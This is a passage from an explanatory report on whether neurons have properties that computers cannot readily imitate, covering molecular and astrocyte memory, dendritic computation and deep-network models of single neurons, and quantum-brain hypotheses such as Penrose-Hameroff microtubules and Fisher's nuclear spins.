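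Human cells from outside the brain also show a simple kind of memory. In a 2024 study, Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues gave such cells either four short, spaced chemical pulses or one long pulse. The spaced pulses activated a gene more strongly and for longer, much as people remember more when they space out their studying. Neurons probably have this ability too. But remembering a few chemical pulses is very different from storing a language. Evolution may also have kept this old cellular machinery in neurons mainly to control when synapses change.

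### Can both views be right?

Gershman's 2023 review, *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, takes the cellular evidence seriously but also gives synapses an important role. Memories can survive changes in synaptic strength, which is one reason to doubt that synaptic strength alone accounts for them. Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory trained mice to fear a place, then gave them a drug that blocks the production of proteins. The mice no longer showed fear there, and the neurons involved in the memory had lost their stronger synapses. But the mice froze in fear when the experimenters activated those neurons with light, so the information had survived somewhere.

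The memory could have been stored in the connections between the neurons rather than inside them. Tonegawa's team found that the neurons had kept their particular pattern of connections. They suggested that this pattern held the memory, and that the strength of the synapses affected how easily the mouse could recall it.

Gershman proposes that synapses store what the brain needs to quickly infer the causes of its current sensations, for example that a rustle in the grass means a snake. Molecules inside cells would store a model of how causes produce sensations, which the brain could use to train the synapses. This would explain why both synapses and molecules inside cells change during learning. The proposal remains speculative because nobody knows how a neuron would write such a model into its molecules or read it fast enough to be useful.

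Even if cells do store memories, a computer might easily imitate this. As Marblestone pointed out, a cell may need elaborate machinery to make a change that a computer makes by editing a number. That number could be a Purkinje cell's delay or, for *Aplysia*, each neuron's excitability, rather than a synaptic weight.

Molecular memory would matter more if each cell held a lot of it. If 100 billion neurons each stored a megabyte, a copy would need 100 petabytes, a thousand times as much as one byte for every synapse. That increase would be large but still a constant factor, and no experiment has shown that neurons store learned information on anything like that scale.

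### Memories in astrocytes

Astrocytes are star-shaped cells that support neurons and help control the chemicals around them. They do not fire spikes, but they respond to neural activity with slower changes in calcium. One human astrocyte may touch a million synapses or more.

Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Dmitry Krotov showed in 2025 how a network of neurons and astrocytes could store memories. In their model, activity at a synapse raises calcium in the nearby part of an astrocyte. The calcium affects other parts of the same cell, which then release chemicals that strengthen or weaken the synapses they touch. Learning adjusts how strongly each part of the astrocyte influences the others. When the network receives part of a stored pattern, these interactions help the neurons complete it.

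In a classic model of this kind of memory, the Hopfield network, 1,000 neurons can store about 140 random patterns, and the number of patterns per neuron stays the same as the network grows. In the astrocyte model, the number of patterns per neuron can increase with the size of the network, because N neurons can have up to N² synapses, and an astrocyte can link those synapses in up to N⁴ ordered pairs, each with its own adjustable strength.

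Experiments show that astrocytes have some role in memory, but not yet that they store memories. In 2024, Benjamin Deneen's laboratory marked astrocytes that had been active while mice learned to fear a place. When the researchers later reactivated those astrocytes in a safe place, the mice froze. This shows that astrocytes can trigger recall, but the memory could still be stored in the neurons they affect.

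The model runs on an ordinary computer, and one of its special cases is closely related to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A full-sized copy could need much more memory. An astrocyte that touches a million synapses has 10¹² ordered pairs of them, so storing one byte per pair would take a terabyte for a single cell, and a human brain has tens of billions of astrocytes. But a real astrocyte probably can't adjust all those pairs independently, because calcium and other signals spread through shared branches. The memory needed would depend on how many of its connections can change separately, which nobody has measured.

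## How much does a single neuron compute?

A unit in an artificial network adds up its weighted inputs and applies one simple formula to the total. Neuroscientists call this model of a neuron a point neuron because it ignores where on the cell each input arrives. If real neurons work in roughly this way, a chip can do the work of one with very little computation. Sutskever's suggestion that neurons "do more compute than we think" requires them to be more complicated than this, and most of the evidence that they are comes from dendrites.

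### Spikes in the branches

Dendrites can produce electrical spikes of their own. Researchers once thought that they only carried signals to the cell body, with distant inputs arriving weaker than near ones. Many dendritic spikes depend on NMDA receptors, channels at synapses that pass much current only when another neuron has released the chemical glutamate there and the voltage inside the dendrite is already higher than usual. At the resting voltage, magnesium ions block nearly all the channels.

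Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, simulate human neurons in which the share of NMDA channels unblocked at V millivolts is 1/(1 + e^(−0.077V)/3.57). That share is about 1% at the resting voltage of −75 millivolts, 14% at −40 and 43% at −20. Current through the open channels raises the voltage, and the higher voltage unblocks more channels. If enough nearby synapses are active together, this feedback produces an NMDA spike.

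An NMDA spike spreads only about 30 micrometres along a branch and lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026, *Local processors*). Sodium channels produce smaller local spikes that last a few milliseconds. Calcium spikes start in the upper dendrites, can spread widely, and often make the whole cell fire a burst. Several NMDA spikes can together set off a calcium spike, so one dendritic spike can depend on others.

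The effect of an input therefore depends on its position. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues simulated a human cell in which about 35 synapses had to be active together on one branch to trigger an NMDA spike. Forty active synapses on that branch would trigger one, but 40 spread over ten similar branches would not. A point neuron with equal weights would respond the same way in both cases.

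In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel proposed treating a pyramidal neuron as a small two-layer network. Each dendritic branch adds up its own inputs and applies an S-shaped function to the sum, and the cell body adds up the results. *Multiclass Classification by Adaptive Network of Dendritic Neurons with Binary Synapses* notes that this model could predict how fast a much more detailed simulated cell would fire. The model is still a good first description of what dendrites contribute.

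### Exclusive-or in a human dendrite

Exclusive-or is a classic test of whether a unit does more than add its inputs. The correct output is 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

| Input X | Input Y | OR | AND | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a unit gives X a weight of a and Y a weight of b, and outputs 1 when the total is above a threshold t.

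1. With both inputs at 0, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so t cannot be negative.
2. X alone must produce a 1, so a is greater than t. Y alone must too, so b is greater than t.
3. With both inputs at 1, the total is a + b, which is greater than 2t and therefore greater than t. The unit outputs 1, which is wrong.

The first artificial networks could compute AND, OR and NOT, as *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* explains, but needed another layer to compute exclusive-or.

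The proof assumes that a larger total never turns the output off. A unit that fired only when its total was between 0.5 and 1.5 could compute exclusive-or with two weights of 1. Gidon et al. (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found a similar response in slices of human cortex. Certain calcium spikes in the dendrites were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them, and smaller when it was stronger. In a simulation based on these recordings, a dendrite responded to either of two groups of inputs but not to both together.

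*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes how a human pyramidal neuron could combine several logical operations. The main upper dendrite computes exclusive-or, and other branches compute AND through NMDA spikes. The cell body computes OR, because it fires when any of these branches excites it enough.

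The exclusive-or depends on timing. When Li and colleagues activated the synapses at random, independent moments, their simulated cell fired when either group of inputs was active alone and stayed silent when both were. This worked in cells of three shapes, whether the synapses were close together or scattered, but failed when all the synapses in a group were active at the same instant. The simulation assumed the shrinking calcium spikes from the earlier work. In the model, a spike that starts 10 millivolts above the threshold, for example, has only 43% of the full current. The results therefore show when the effect would survive in a cell that has such spikes, but they aren't new evidence that cells have them.

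We also don't know whether these spikes are unique to humans. According to ECN Berlin, Matthew Larkum, who worked on the recordings, said almost nothing was known about the same dendrites in other species.

Exclusive-or takes so little computing that three ordinary units are enough. One computes OR, another computes AND, and the third fires if the OR unit is active and the AND unit is not. *Single organic electrochemical neuron capable of anticoincidence detection* (2025) describes an artificial neuron whose "dendrite" is a single organic transistor that conducts best at an intermediate voltage. The human recordings are good evidence that the point neuron is too simple a model, but they are not evidence that chips can't do the same computation.

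### Imitating a rat neuron with a deep network

In a 2021 paper, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure the complexity of a whole neuron. They started with a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, with 1,278 input channels. They trained artificial neural networks to predict the simulated cell's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the signals it received.

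The researchers added layers to a network until it matched the simulated cell with about 99% accuracy. This took five to eight layers and, in most cases, about 1,000 units, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*. Beniaguev had expected three or four layers to be enough. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer could imitate it. Most of the layers were therefore needed to imitate the way NMDA receptors make nearby inputs interact.

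The 99% is a score called AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. The share of milliseconds predicted correctly would be a poor measure, because a cell that fires once a second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, and a program that never predicted a spike would be right 99.9% of the time. The researchers counted an AUC of 0.991 as good enough. For a cell that fires once a second, a network with that score still ranks, on average, about nine of each second's 999 silent milliseconds above a real spike.

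People have often taken the result to mean that one neuron is equivalent to a deep network of 1,000 units. Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind suggested to Quanta Magazine that a 50-layer image-recognition network might be equivalent to ten real neurons in a chain. London was more cautious and said the relationship between the number of layers and complexity "is not obvious". A network with a single, very wide layer might also be able to imitate the cell, though it would probably need far more data and time to learn.

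### Human and rat neurons

Aizenbud and colleagues, who include all three of the 2021 researchers, adapted the method to compare species. They used the same three-layer network, with 128 units per layer, for every cell and measured how well it imitated each one, rather than looking for a network big enough to do so. They simulated 12 rat and 12 human pyramidal cells from several layers of the cortex and trained the network on more than a day of simulated activity from each.

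The complexity index is ½·log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)), which is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. It averaged 0.22 for rat cells and 0.38 for human cells. These averages correspond to AUCs about 0.0028 and 0.0058 below a perfect score of 1, so the network's error was roughly twice as large for human cells.

The total surface area of a cell's dendrites alone accounted for 74% of the variation in the index between cells. When the researchers gave every cell rat synapses, the gap between the species narrowed but did not close. The stronger currents and steeper voltage response of human synapses raised the index considerably when combined, but either feature alone had little effect. These synapse values come from an earlier set of models, *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2018), and the steeper response is not settled because another group's measurements conflict with it.

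In the researchers' data release, *FCI neuron TCNs*, all 24 cells reached an AUC above 0.99 with only three layers. By the 2021 study's standard, three layers were nearly or fully enough even for the human cells. One likely reason is that the models' dendrites had NMDA receptors but could not produce calcium or sodium spikes. The comparison therefore leaves out the human calcium spikes that Gidon et al. found, and may underestimate how complex human cells are.

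Tore, Monni and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, suggest that one human pyramidal neuron could do computations similar to those of a multilayered rodent network. The index cannot support such a strong claim, since it measures only how hard a cell is to imitate with one type of network. Longer dendrites let branches work more independently, and Shapira and colleagues report that a simulated human cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. But signals from distant branches also fade more before they reach the cell body.

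Human cortex has about as much dendrite per cubic millimetre as mouse cortex, but divides it among fewer, larger neurons. Kanari, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Of mice and men*, put the average length of a cell's dendrites at 11.6 millimetres in people and 5.5 in mice. A cubic millimetre of cortex has about 25,700 neurons in people and 137,600 in mice. The total length of dendrite in that volume is nearly the same, at about 1,340 metres in people and 1,240 in mice.

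### A much smaller imitation

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the 2021 network was so large because it was the wrong type of network. It was a temporal convolutional network, which has no memory. To predict the neuron's output at each millisecond, it uses a stretch of past input, with separate weights for each moment in that stretch. If the first layer has 128 units that each receive 1,278 inputs over 54 milliseconds, that layer alone has 8.8 million weights.

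A real neuron doesn't need to look back, because its voltage and chemistry already reflect what has happened to it. The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, or ELM neuron, works in the same way. It has a set of memory units, each holding one number that fades with time. In each millisecond it does the following:

1. Each synapse keeps a fading trace, s, of the signals it has recently received.
2. A small network with one hidden layer, f, takes all the traces and the current memory, m, and proposes new values for the memory.
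3. Each memory unit mixes its old value with the proposed one. In simplified form, new m = λ × old m + (1 − λ) × f(s, old m).
4. Weighted sums of the memory units give the predicted voltage and the probability of a spike.

The number λ determines how quickly a memory unit's value decays. It equals e^(−1/τ), where τ is the unit's timescale in milliseconds. A unit with a timescale of 25 milliseconds keeps 96% of its value from one millisecond to the next, 37% after 25 milliseconds and 2% after 100. Training sets each unit's timescale along with the weights.

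The ELM neuron needed about 20 memory units to match the simulated rat cell well. Traditional simplified models of neurons typically have only the voltage and perhaps one or two other such quantities. Timescales of around 25 milliseconds, typical of the voltage in cortical neurons, were the most useful. The hidden layer was also necessary, which confirms that the cell does more than add its inputs.

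With 20 memory units, the model has 40 hidden units. Each hidden unit receives 1,278 traces and 20 memory values, which takes 51,920 weights in total, and another 800 weights connect the hidden units back to the memory. Nearly all of the model's 53,000 parameters therefore come from connecting every synapse separately to every hidden unit.

A branched version avoids this by first adding up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite, so that the small network receives only one number per branch. It needed about 8,000 parameters, though one version with 45 branches still passed the 0.991 threshold with 5,329. Grouping the inputs this way worked only when they were neighbours on the simulated dendrite. This fits the two-layer picture of 2003, in which inputs add up within a branch before anything more complicated happens.

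| Network that matched the simulated rat cell | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network (2021) | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 |
| Branched ELM neuron | 8,104 |

The cell was the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the networks used to imitate it. The number of parameters a network needs depends on how well its inductive bias suits the cell. A successful imitation shows that a network of that size is enough, but a much smaller one might also be. A point neuron with 1,278 inputs has 1,279 parameters, counting its threshold, and the branched ELM neuron has only about six times as many. This doesn't mean the cell is six times as complex as a point neuron, just as the earlier result didn't mean it was 1,000 times as complex.

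Depth is no better as a measure of how much a neuron computes. The ELM neuron has only one hidden layer but reuses it every millisecond, so a signal can pass through it 25 times in 25 milliseconds. A network without memory needs extra layers or a longer window of past input to do such repeated processing. The need for five to eight layers was therefore specific to one type of network.

The amount of computation these models need is more informative for comparing neurons with chips. Each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, so imitating one neuron in real time takes about 20 billion FLOP/s with the 2021 network, 100 million with the ELM neuron, and 16 million with the branched version. Better modelling reduced the computation needed by a factor of more than 1,000, and nobody knows how much further it can fall.

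A large ELM neuron can also learn difficult tasks by itself. In one, the model receives a 128-by-128-pixel image one pixel at a time and must determine whether a path connects two dots. An ELM neuron with 150 memory units was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But this model was much bigger than the one that matched the rat cell, and it learned through a form of backpropagation that neurons probably can't use. Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from this result about what single neurons can learn.

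### More neurons or richer ones

After the 2021 study, Segev called on AI researchers to replace each simple unit in their networks with a small deep network that acts like a neuron. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought it an open question whether this would help, since the same resources could go toward more simple units instead.

Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* by building networks of ELM neurons. A network of N neurons, each with k parameters for its internal computing and c for its connections, has N × (k + c) parameters in total. They varied N, k and c on two tasks, adding two spoken digits and predicting the next character in Wikipedia text.

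Adding neurons helped, and so did making each neuron more complex. For a fixed total budget, the best networks had an intermediate number of neurons of intermediate complexity. Networks with very simple neurons or very few neurons did much worse. On the text task, the best choice for one budget was 512 neurons with 15 memory units each. With four times that budget, it was best to increase both, to 1,024 neurons with 25 memory units each.

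They explain this by treating each neuron as a noisy channel that carries part of the information the task needs. Their estimate of the total information is

½ × [log₂(1 + S/1^β) + log₂(1 + S/2^β) + … + log₂(1 + S/N^β)],

where S is the strength of a neuron's useful signal relative to its noise. Richer neurons have a higher S. The number β measures how much the neurons repeat one another, and the higher it is, the less each further neuron adds.

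If a neuron's signal is a tenth as strong as its noise, doubling the signal nearly doubles the information it carries, from 0.07 to 0.13 bits. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, doubling it adds half a bit to 3.3 bits, and it would be better to use the parameters for another neuron. But a new neuron also adds little if the existing ones already carry most of what it could contribute. The best network balances these two kinds of diminishing returns.

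Richer neurons helped more when the budget was large or when each neuron had few connections, because such sparsely connected neurons tended to repeat one another. They helped less when their memory covered only very short timescales or they had no hidden layer, since extra parameters then did less to reduce the noise. The theory predicts that making a neuron richer stops helping beyond a certain size.

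Good wiring can partly replace complexity within the neuron. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, gave each neuron either neighbouring sound frequencies or a random selection of them. Neighbouring frequencies led to better recognition of spoken digits, but the advantage shrank as the neurons gained memory units and disappeared for those with the most. A similar advantage in recognising gestures shrank but did not disappear. Neurons with more memory units could apparently learn which inputs belonged together.

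These results make it plausible that neurons evolved complicated dendrites because they were a good use of limited resources. The human cortex, with its fewer and larger cells, would fit this idea. But the brain is limited mainly by energy and space, while these experiments mostly counted parameters. Intermediate neurons also performed best when the researchers fixed the number of arithmetic operations or the running time, which matters more for chips. The experiments compared only networks of ELM neurons with each other, so they don't show that such networks would beat the best conventional ones.

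### From simulated cells to living ones

The networks of 2021 and 2023 imitated a computer simulation of a neuron, which contained only processes that its programmers knew about and could compute on ordinary chips. Imitating it could not have revealed an exotic property of real neurons. The computational neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Quanta Magazine that the work compares "a model to a model" and that real neurons might be even more complex.

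A direct test would require recording every signal a living neuron receives through its thousands of synapses, along with the spikes it produces. Experimenters cannot yet do this. The 2026 study of ELM networks mentions fitting single neurons to voltage recordings, but those recordings come from the same simulated rat cell.

Simple models have done fairly well in more limited comparisons with real cells. In 2007 and 2008 competitions to predict the spikes of recorded neurons, simple models with one extra quantity, such as a threshold that changes after each spike, performed best. However, the experimenters injected current directly into the cells, which mostly bypassed the dendrites.

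Other experimenters tested dendrites by using light to release glutamate at chosen synapses. *Dendritic nonlinearities are tuned for efficient spike-based computations in cortical circuits* (2015) presents a theory of how a dendrite should combine its inputs, given the patterns of activity it normally receives in a living animal. The theory accurately predicted how two types of pyramidal cells responded to this stimulation. This supports the view that fairly simple mathematics can describe what dendrites do, at least for a few inputs at a time in a slice of tissue.

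None of these models covers learning. The simulated rat cell's synapses kept the same strengths, whereas a living neuron strengthens and weakens its synapses, grows new ones and can change how easily its branches produce spikes. A full imitation would need rules for all these changes and would have to store whatever the rules depend on. If the rules depend only on a fading trace at each synapse, as in behavioural timescale plasticity, the computation needed might rise by a small factor. It could rise much more if each branch or synapse follows complicated rules of its own. We cannot find out which is true by imitating a cell with fixed synapses.

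## Do quantum effects play a part in learning?

People who think simulations leave out some process in neurons often suggest quantum effects. A quantum system can be in a superposition, which is a combination of states that an ordinary object can be in only one at a time.

Quantum physics underlies the brain's chemistry. In some enzymes, for example, hydrogen nuclei pass through energy barriers they lack the energy to climb. Gassab, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum*, rank this among the best-established quantum effects in living things. When chemists substitute heavier forms of hydrogen, these reactions slow down in ways that classical models often cannot explain. But transistors also depend on quantum physics, and a model of a neuron can use a reaction's measured rate without deriving it from quantum physics.

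A much stronger claim is that delicate quantum states, such as the directions in which atomic nuclei spin, affect neural signals. An even stronger claim is that the brain learns better by computing with these states. A quantum state could, like temperature, affect whether a neuron fires without being used to compute anything.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Roger Penrose looked for quantum effects in the brain because of a mathematical argument, which he made in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The argument uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules that a program can apply. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

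Gödel showed how to write, for any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which would contradict G and make F inconsistent. So F cannot prove G, which means G is true.

Penrose's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Suppose that some program F can prove exactly the mathematical statements that people can recognise as true.
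2. Mathematicians know that their methods are sound. If they learned that those methods amounted to F, they would know that F was consistent.
3. They could then write down G for this system and recognise that it was true.
4. F cannot prove G.
5. Mathematicians can therefore recognise a truth that F cannot prove, which contradicts the first step. So no program can do everything that mathematicians do.

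Most logicians who have written about the argument reject it, usually because of step 2. Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To go further than F, people would have to know that F was consistent. A program that captured all human mathematical reasoning might be too complicated for anyone to check for consistency. Mathematicians have also been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on axioms that seemed obviously true until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

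Penrose replied that mathematicians do not need to inspect F, because they cannot seriously doubt their own methods. But the philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that a reasoner who is certain of its own soundness runs into a contradiction whether or not it is a program. If so, Penrose's contradiction counts against that certainty rather than against the idea that people are programs. Gödel concluded only that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems people can never solve.

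If Penrose were right, the brain would have an exotic property in the strongest sense, because no computer could learn all the mathematics that people can, even with unlimited data and time. But the argument doesn't apply to learning to see, speak or drive. It hardly applies to most mathematics either, because nearly all the theorems people have proved follow from the standard axioms of set theory, and a program can list the consequences of those axioms one by one.

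An ordinary quantum computer would not give people this ability, because a Turing machine can simulate one given enough time. Penrose therefore proposes new physics, in which gravity makes superpositions collapse into single states and no program can calculate the outcome. No experiment has shown such a process.

### Superpositions in microtubules

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape and transport materials. The wall of a microtubule has 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, describe a process with roughly these steps:

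1. A tubulin molecule can take different shapes, and the state of an electron in a pocket inside it helps determine which. The molecule can therefore enter a superposition of shapes.
2. A gel of another protein, actin, forms around the microtubules and isolates them while many tubulins compute together.
3. The different shapes put the molecules' mass in slightly different places. Gravity makes this superposition unstable, and it collapses.
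4. The gel becomes liquid again, which allows the resulting shapes to influence the rest of the cell.

A larger superposition collapses sooner. By calculation, a superposition of a billion tubulins (a tenth of the tubulin in about 1,000 neurons) would collapse in half a second, and one of 20 billion would collapse in 25 milliseconds.

The last step is the vaguest. Hagan and colleagues note that cycles of actin gel formation accompany the release of chemical signals at synapses, but they don't explain how a particular pattern of tubulin shapes would make a neuron fire. The proposal predicts that superpositions in microtubules can last for tens of milliseconds or more, and that anaesthetic gases work at least partly by disturbing the electrons in protein pockets. If so, changes to microtubules might alter the effects of anaesthesia.

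### How long could a superposition last?

Superpositions are fragile because anything that interacts with a system can carry away information about its state. This process, called decoherence, leaves the system behaving as if it were in just one of the possible states. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) estimated how quickly decoherence happens in neurons.

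When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A superposition of firing and not firing would therefore put a million ions on both sides of the membrane at once, about 10 nanometres apart. A collision with a water molecule is enough to reveal which side an ion is on. A single ion would stay in superposition for about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, the first collision comes about a million times sooner.

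Tegmark also considered an electrical disturbance travelling along a microtubule in a superposition of two positions. He calculated that nearby ions would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hagan and colleagues agree that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing, and say their theory doesn't need this. But they object that Tegmark's microtubule calculation is about a different model from theirs.

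| Superposition | Estimated duration | Time for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ s | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ s for a neuron to fire |
| Disturbance at two places on a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ s | 5 × 10⁻⁷ s to cross a short microtubule |
| Tubulin in two shapes (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ s | 0.025 to 0.5 s for gravity to cause collapse |
| The same, shielded by gel and ordered water (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ s | 0.025 to 0.5 s for gravity to cause collapse |

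Most of the difference between the two sides' microtubule estimates comes from the distance they assumed between superposed states. Tegmark assumed at least 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule. Hagan and colleagues assumed that each atomic nucleus is displaced only by about its own width, which is roughly ten million times less. They also treated tubulin as a molecule with positive and negative ends rather than as a net charge, and allowed for water weakening electric forces.

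They also point out that under Tegmark's formula, superpositions last for less time as the temperature falls, the opposite of what experimenters observe. This is a fair criticism of the formula as a general law, but their own revised formula has the same fault. The criticism also doesn't show that Tegmark's estimate is badly wrong at body temperature.

A more serious problem is that the revised estimate uses the electrical properties of one tubulin molecule, whereas the half-second collapse requires a billion molecules in a shared superposition. If disturbing any one molecule is enough to destroy the shared state, and the molecules are disturbed independently, the state would last about a billionth as long. That would bring the time back to around 10⁻¹³ seconds, and the gel would have to provide far more protection than Hagan and colleagues calculate.

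Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, concluded that decoherence rules out the Penrose-Hameroff model. But they thought Tegmark went too far in rejecting quantum models of the brain generally, since the calculations covered only specific cases. Nobody has measured a superposition of tubulin shapes lasting anywhere near as long as the model requires. Gassab and colleagues describe broader claims about quantum computation in microtubules as "speculative and controversial".

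### Light and anaesthesia

Recent experiments have looked at a different quantum effect in microtubules. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. If many tryptophans share the absorbed energy in a superposition, they can emit light faster than they would separately, an effect called superradiance. A 2024 study by Nathan Babcock and others reported signs of this in microtubules.

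In *Engineering quantum optical responses of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations and ultraviolet spectroscopy*, Gassab and Craddock (2026) measured the share of absorbed light that pig tubulin re-emitted, both as separate molecules and assembled into microtubules. With light of 280 nanometres, microtubules re-emitted a larger share, which agrees with the earlier report. The increase was between 6% and 47%, depending on how they corrected for light that the microtubules scattered. At 295 nanometres, which tests tryptophan more specifically, the result ranged from a 59% decrease to a 13% increase, so the experiment did not establish whether the share rose or fell.

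The researchers' simulations predicted an increase of only about 5%. Random variation in the molecules' positions made the strongest superradiance much weaker than in a perfectly regular microtubule. Even a clear result would show only that tubulin has an unusual optical property, because the experiment used purified protein and an ultraviolet lamp, and did not test whether such light occurs in neurons or affects their signals.

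In 2024, Michael Wiest's laboratory gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then had them breathe the anaesthetic isoflurane. The treated rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright. The experiment used only a few rats, all male. The result suggests that microtubules influence anaesthesia, as Penrose and Hameroff would expect. But neurons also need microtubules to transport materials, so the drug could change how neurons respond to an anaesthetic without affecting any superposition. Replicating the result would not rule this out. To test the quantum explanation, experimenters would need to change a quantum state without affecting the microtubules' ordinary functions.

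### Fisher's nuclear spins

In *Quantum Cognition* (2015), the physicist Matthew Fisher looked for a quantum state that could survive in warm, wet tissue. The best candidates are atomic nuclei, which behave like tiny magnets and interact only weakly with their surroundings. Fisher chose phosphorus because, apart from hydrogen, it is the only common element in living things whose usual nucleus has a spin of one half. Such a nucleus responds to magnetic fields but not to the stronger disturbances from electric fields.

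Fisher's proposal has a long chain of steps:

1. An enzyme splits pyrophosphate, which contains two phosphorus atoms, into two phosphate ions. Fisher argues that the reaction strongly favours pyrophosphate in which the two spins are entangled, meaning that they share a single quantum state. The spins stay entangled after the ions separate.
2. Phosphate ions combine with calcium to form Posner molecules, each with nine calcium ions and six phosphates. Two Posner molecules become entangled if each contains one phosphate from the same pair.
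3. Neurons take in Posner molecules when they recycle the tiny sacs that release chemical signals. The molecules break up in the acidic sacs and form again inside the cell.
4. Two Posner molecules can bind only if their combined spin state is of the right kind. The bound pair then breaks up easily and releases 18 calcium ions.
5. The calcium makes the neuron release more of its chemical signal, so the next neuron is more likely to fire. Entangled molecules in different neurons could produce correlated firing.

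Fisher estimated that Posner molecules could protect the spins for roughly a day. Nearby hydrogen nuclei produce magnetic fields that would turn a phosphorus spin about 1,000 times per second. But the molecule tumbles about 10¹¹ times per second, so these disturbances nearly cancel out, and the spins' state should last about 10¹¹/(10³)² = 10⁵ seconds. Tegmark's calculations do not refute this estimate, because they concern ions and electrical disturbances rather than nuclear spins.

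Later work has found problems with several steps in Fisher's argument. According to Gassab and colleagues, the surrounding water probably shortens the spins' lifetime, the enzyme reaction seems to be an inefficient way to entangle them, and the molecules may lack the symmetry that the argument requires. Nobody has shown that Posner molecules affect neural signals through their spins.

Fisher suggested a test that doesn't need neurons. Experimenters could make Posner molecules in a solution, divide it between two containers and check whether bursts of calcium in one coincide with bursts in the other. Such a coincidence would not be enough to show entanglement, because pairs of molecules that carried matching labels from the moment they formed could produce correlated reactions without any quantum effect. Gassab and colleagues therefore ask for spin correlations that no classical mixture of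 such pairs could produce.

### Lithium isotopes

Doctors use lithium to treat bipolar disorder. It has two stable isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7, which have nearly the same chemistry but different nuclear spins. Fisher suggested that lithium might replace calcium in Posner molecules and disturb the phosphorus spins, in which case the two isotopes might affect behaviour differently.

A 1986 study reported that rats given lithium-6 were more attentive mothers, while rats given lithium-7 were less so. But the doses varied widely, and there was no sign that the observers were unaware of which isotope each rat had received. *Differential effects of lithium isotopes in a ketamine-induced hyperactivity model of mania* (Ettenberg, Ayala and colleagues, 2020), which Fisher co-authored, reports a better-controlled experiment. It began with 80 male rats, two of which died. The rats ate food containing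 lithium-6, lithium-7, natural lithium or ordinary salt for 41 days. During the last 11 days, 16 rats from each group received daily injections of ketamine, which makes rats run around more. The remaining 14 rats received salt water.

The experimenters measured the rats' movement in a one-hour session on each of the last four days. In the first session, all three kinds of lithium reduced the extra movement by similar amounts. By the fourth, lithium-6 reduced it more, and for longer, than the other two. The clearest comparison between isotopes came from one moment, 25 minutes into the fourth session, when the ketamine's effect peaked. Averaged over the first and fourth sessions, the difference between the four ketamine groups was marginal.

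Lithium-6 also calmed animals more than lithium-7 did, which fits poorly with Fisher's idea. Lithium-7 is more magnetic and should disturb nearby phosphorus spins more, so if lithium calms animals by disturbing those spins, lithium-7 should work better in the simplest version of the theory. Fisher had not predicted a direction, and a more complicated version might explain the result.

*Giant and Opposite Lithium Isotope Effects on Rat Hippocampus Synaptic Activity*, a 2025 paper by Esmaeilpour and colleagues, describes recordings from slices of rat hippocampus that bear more directly on learning. The two lithium isotopes had large and opposite effects on the strength of signals at synapses. They also had smaller but distinct effects on short-term changes in synapses and on the early stages of long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in synaptic strength that many neuroscientists think contributes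 to memory.

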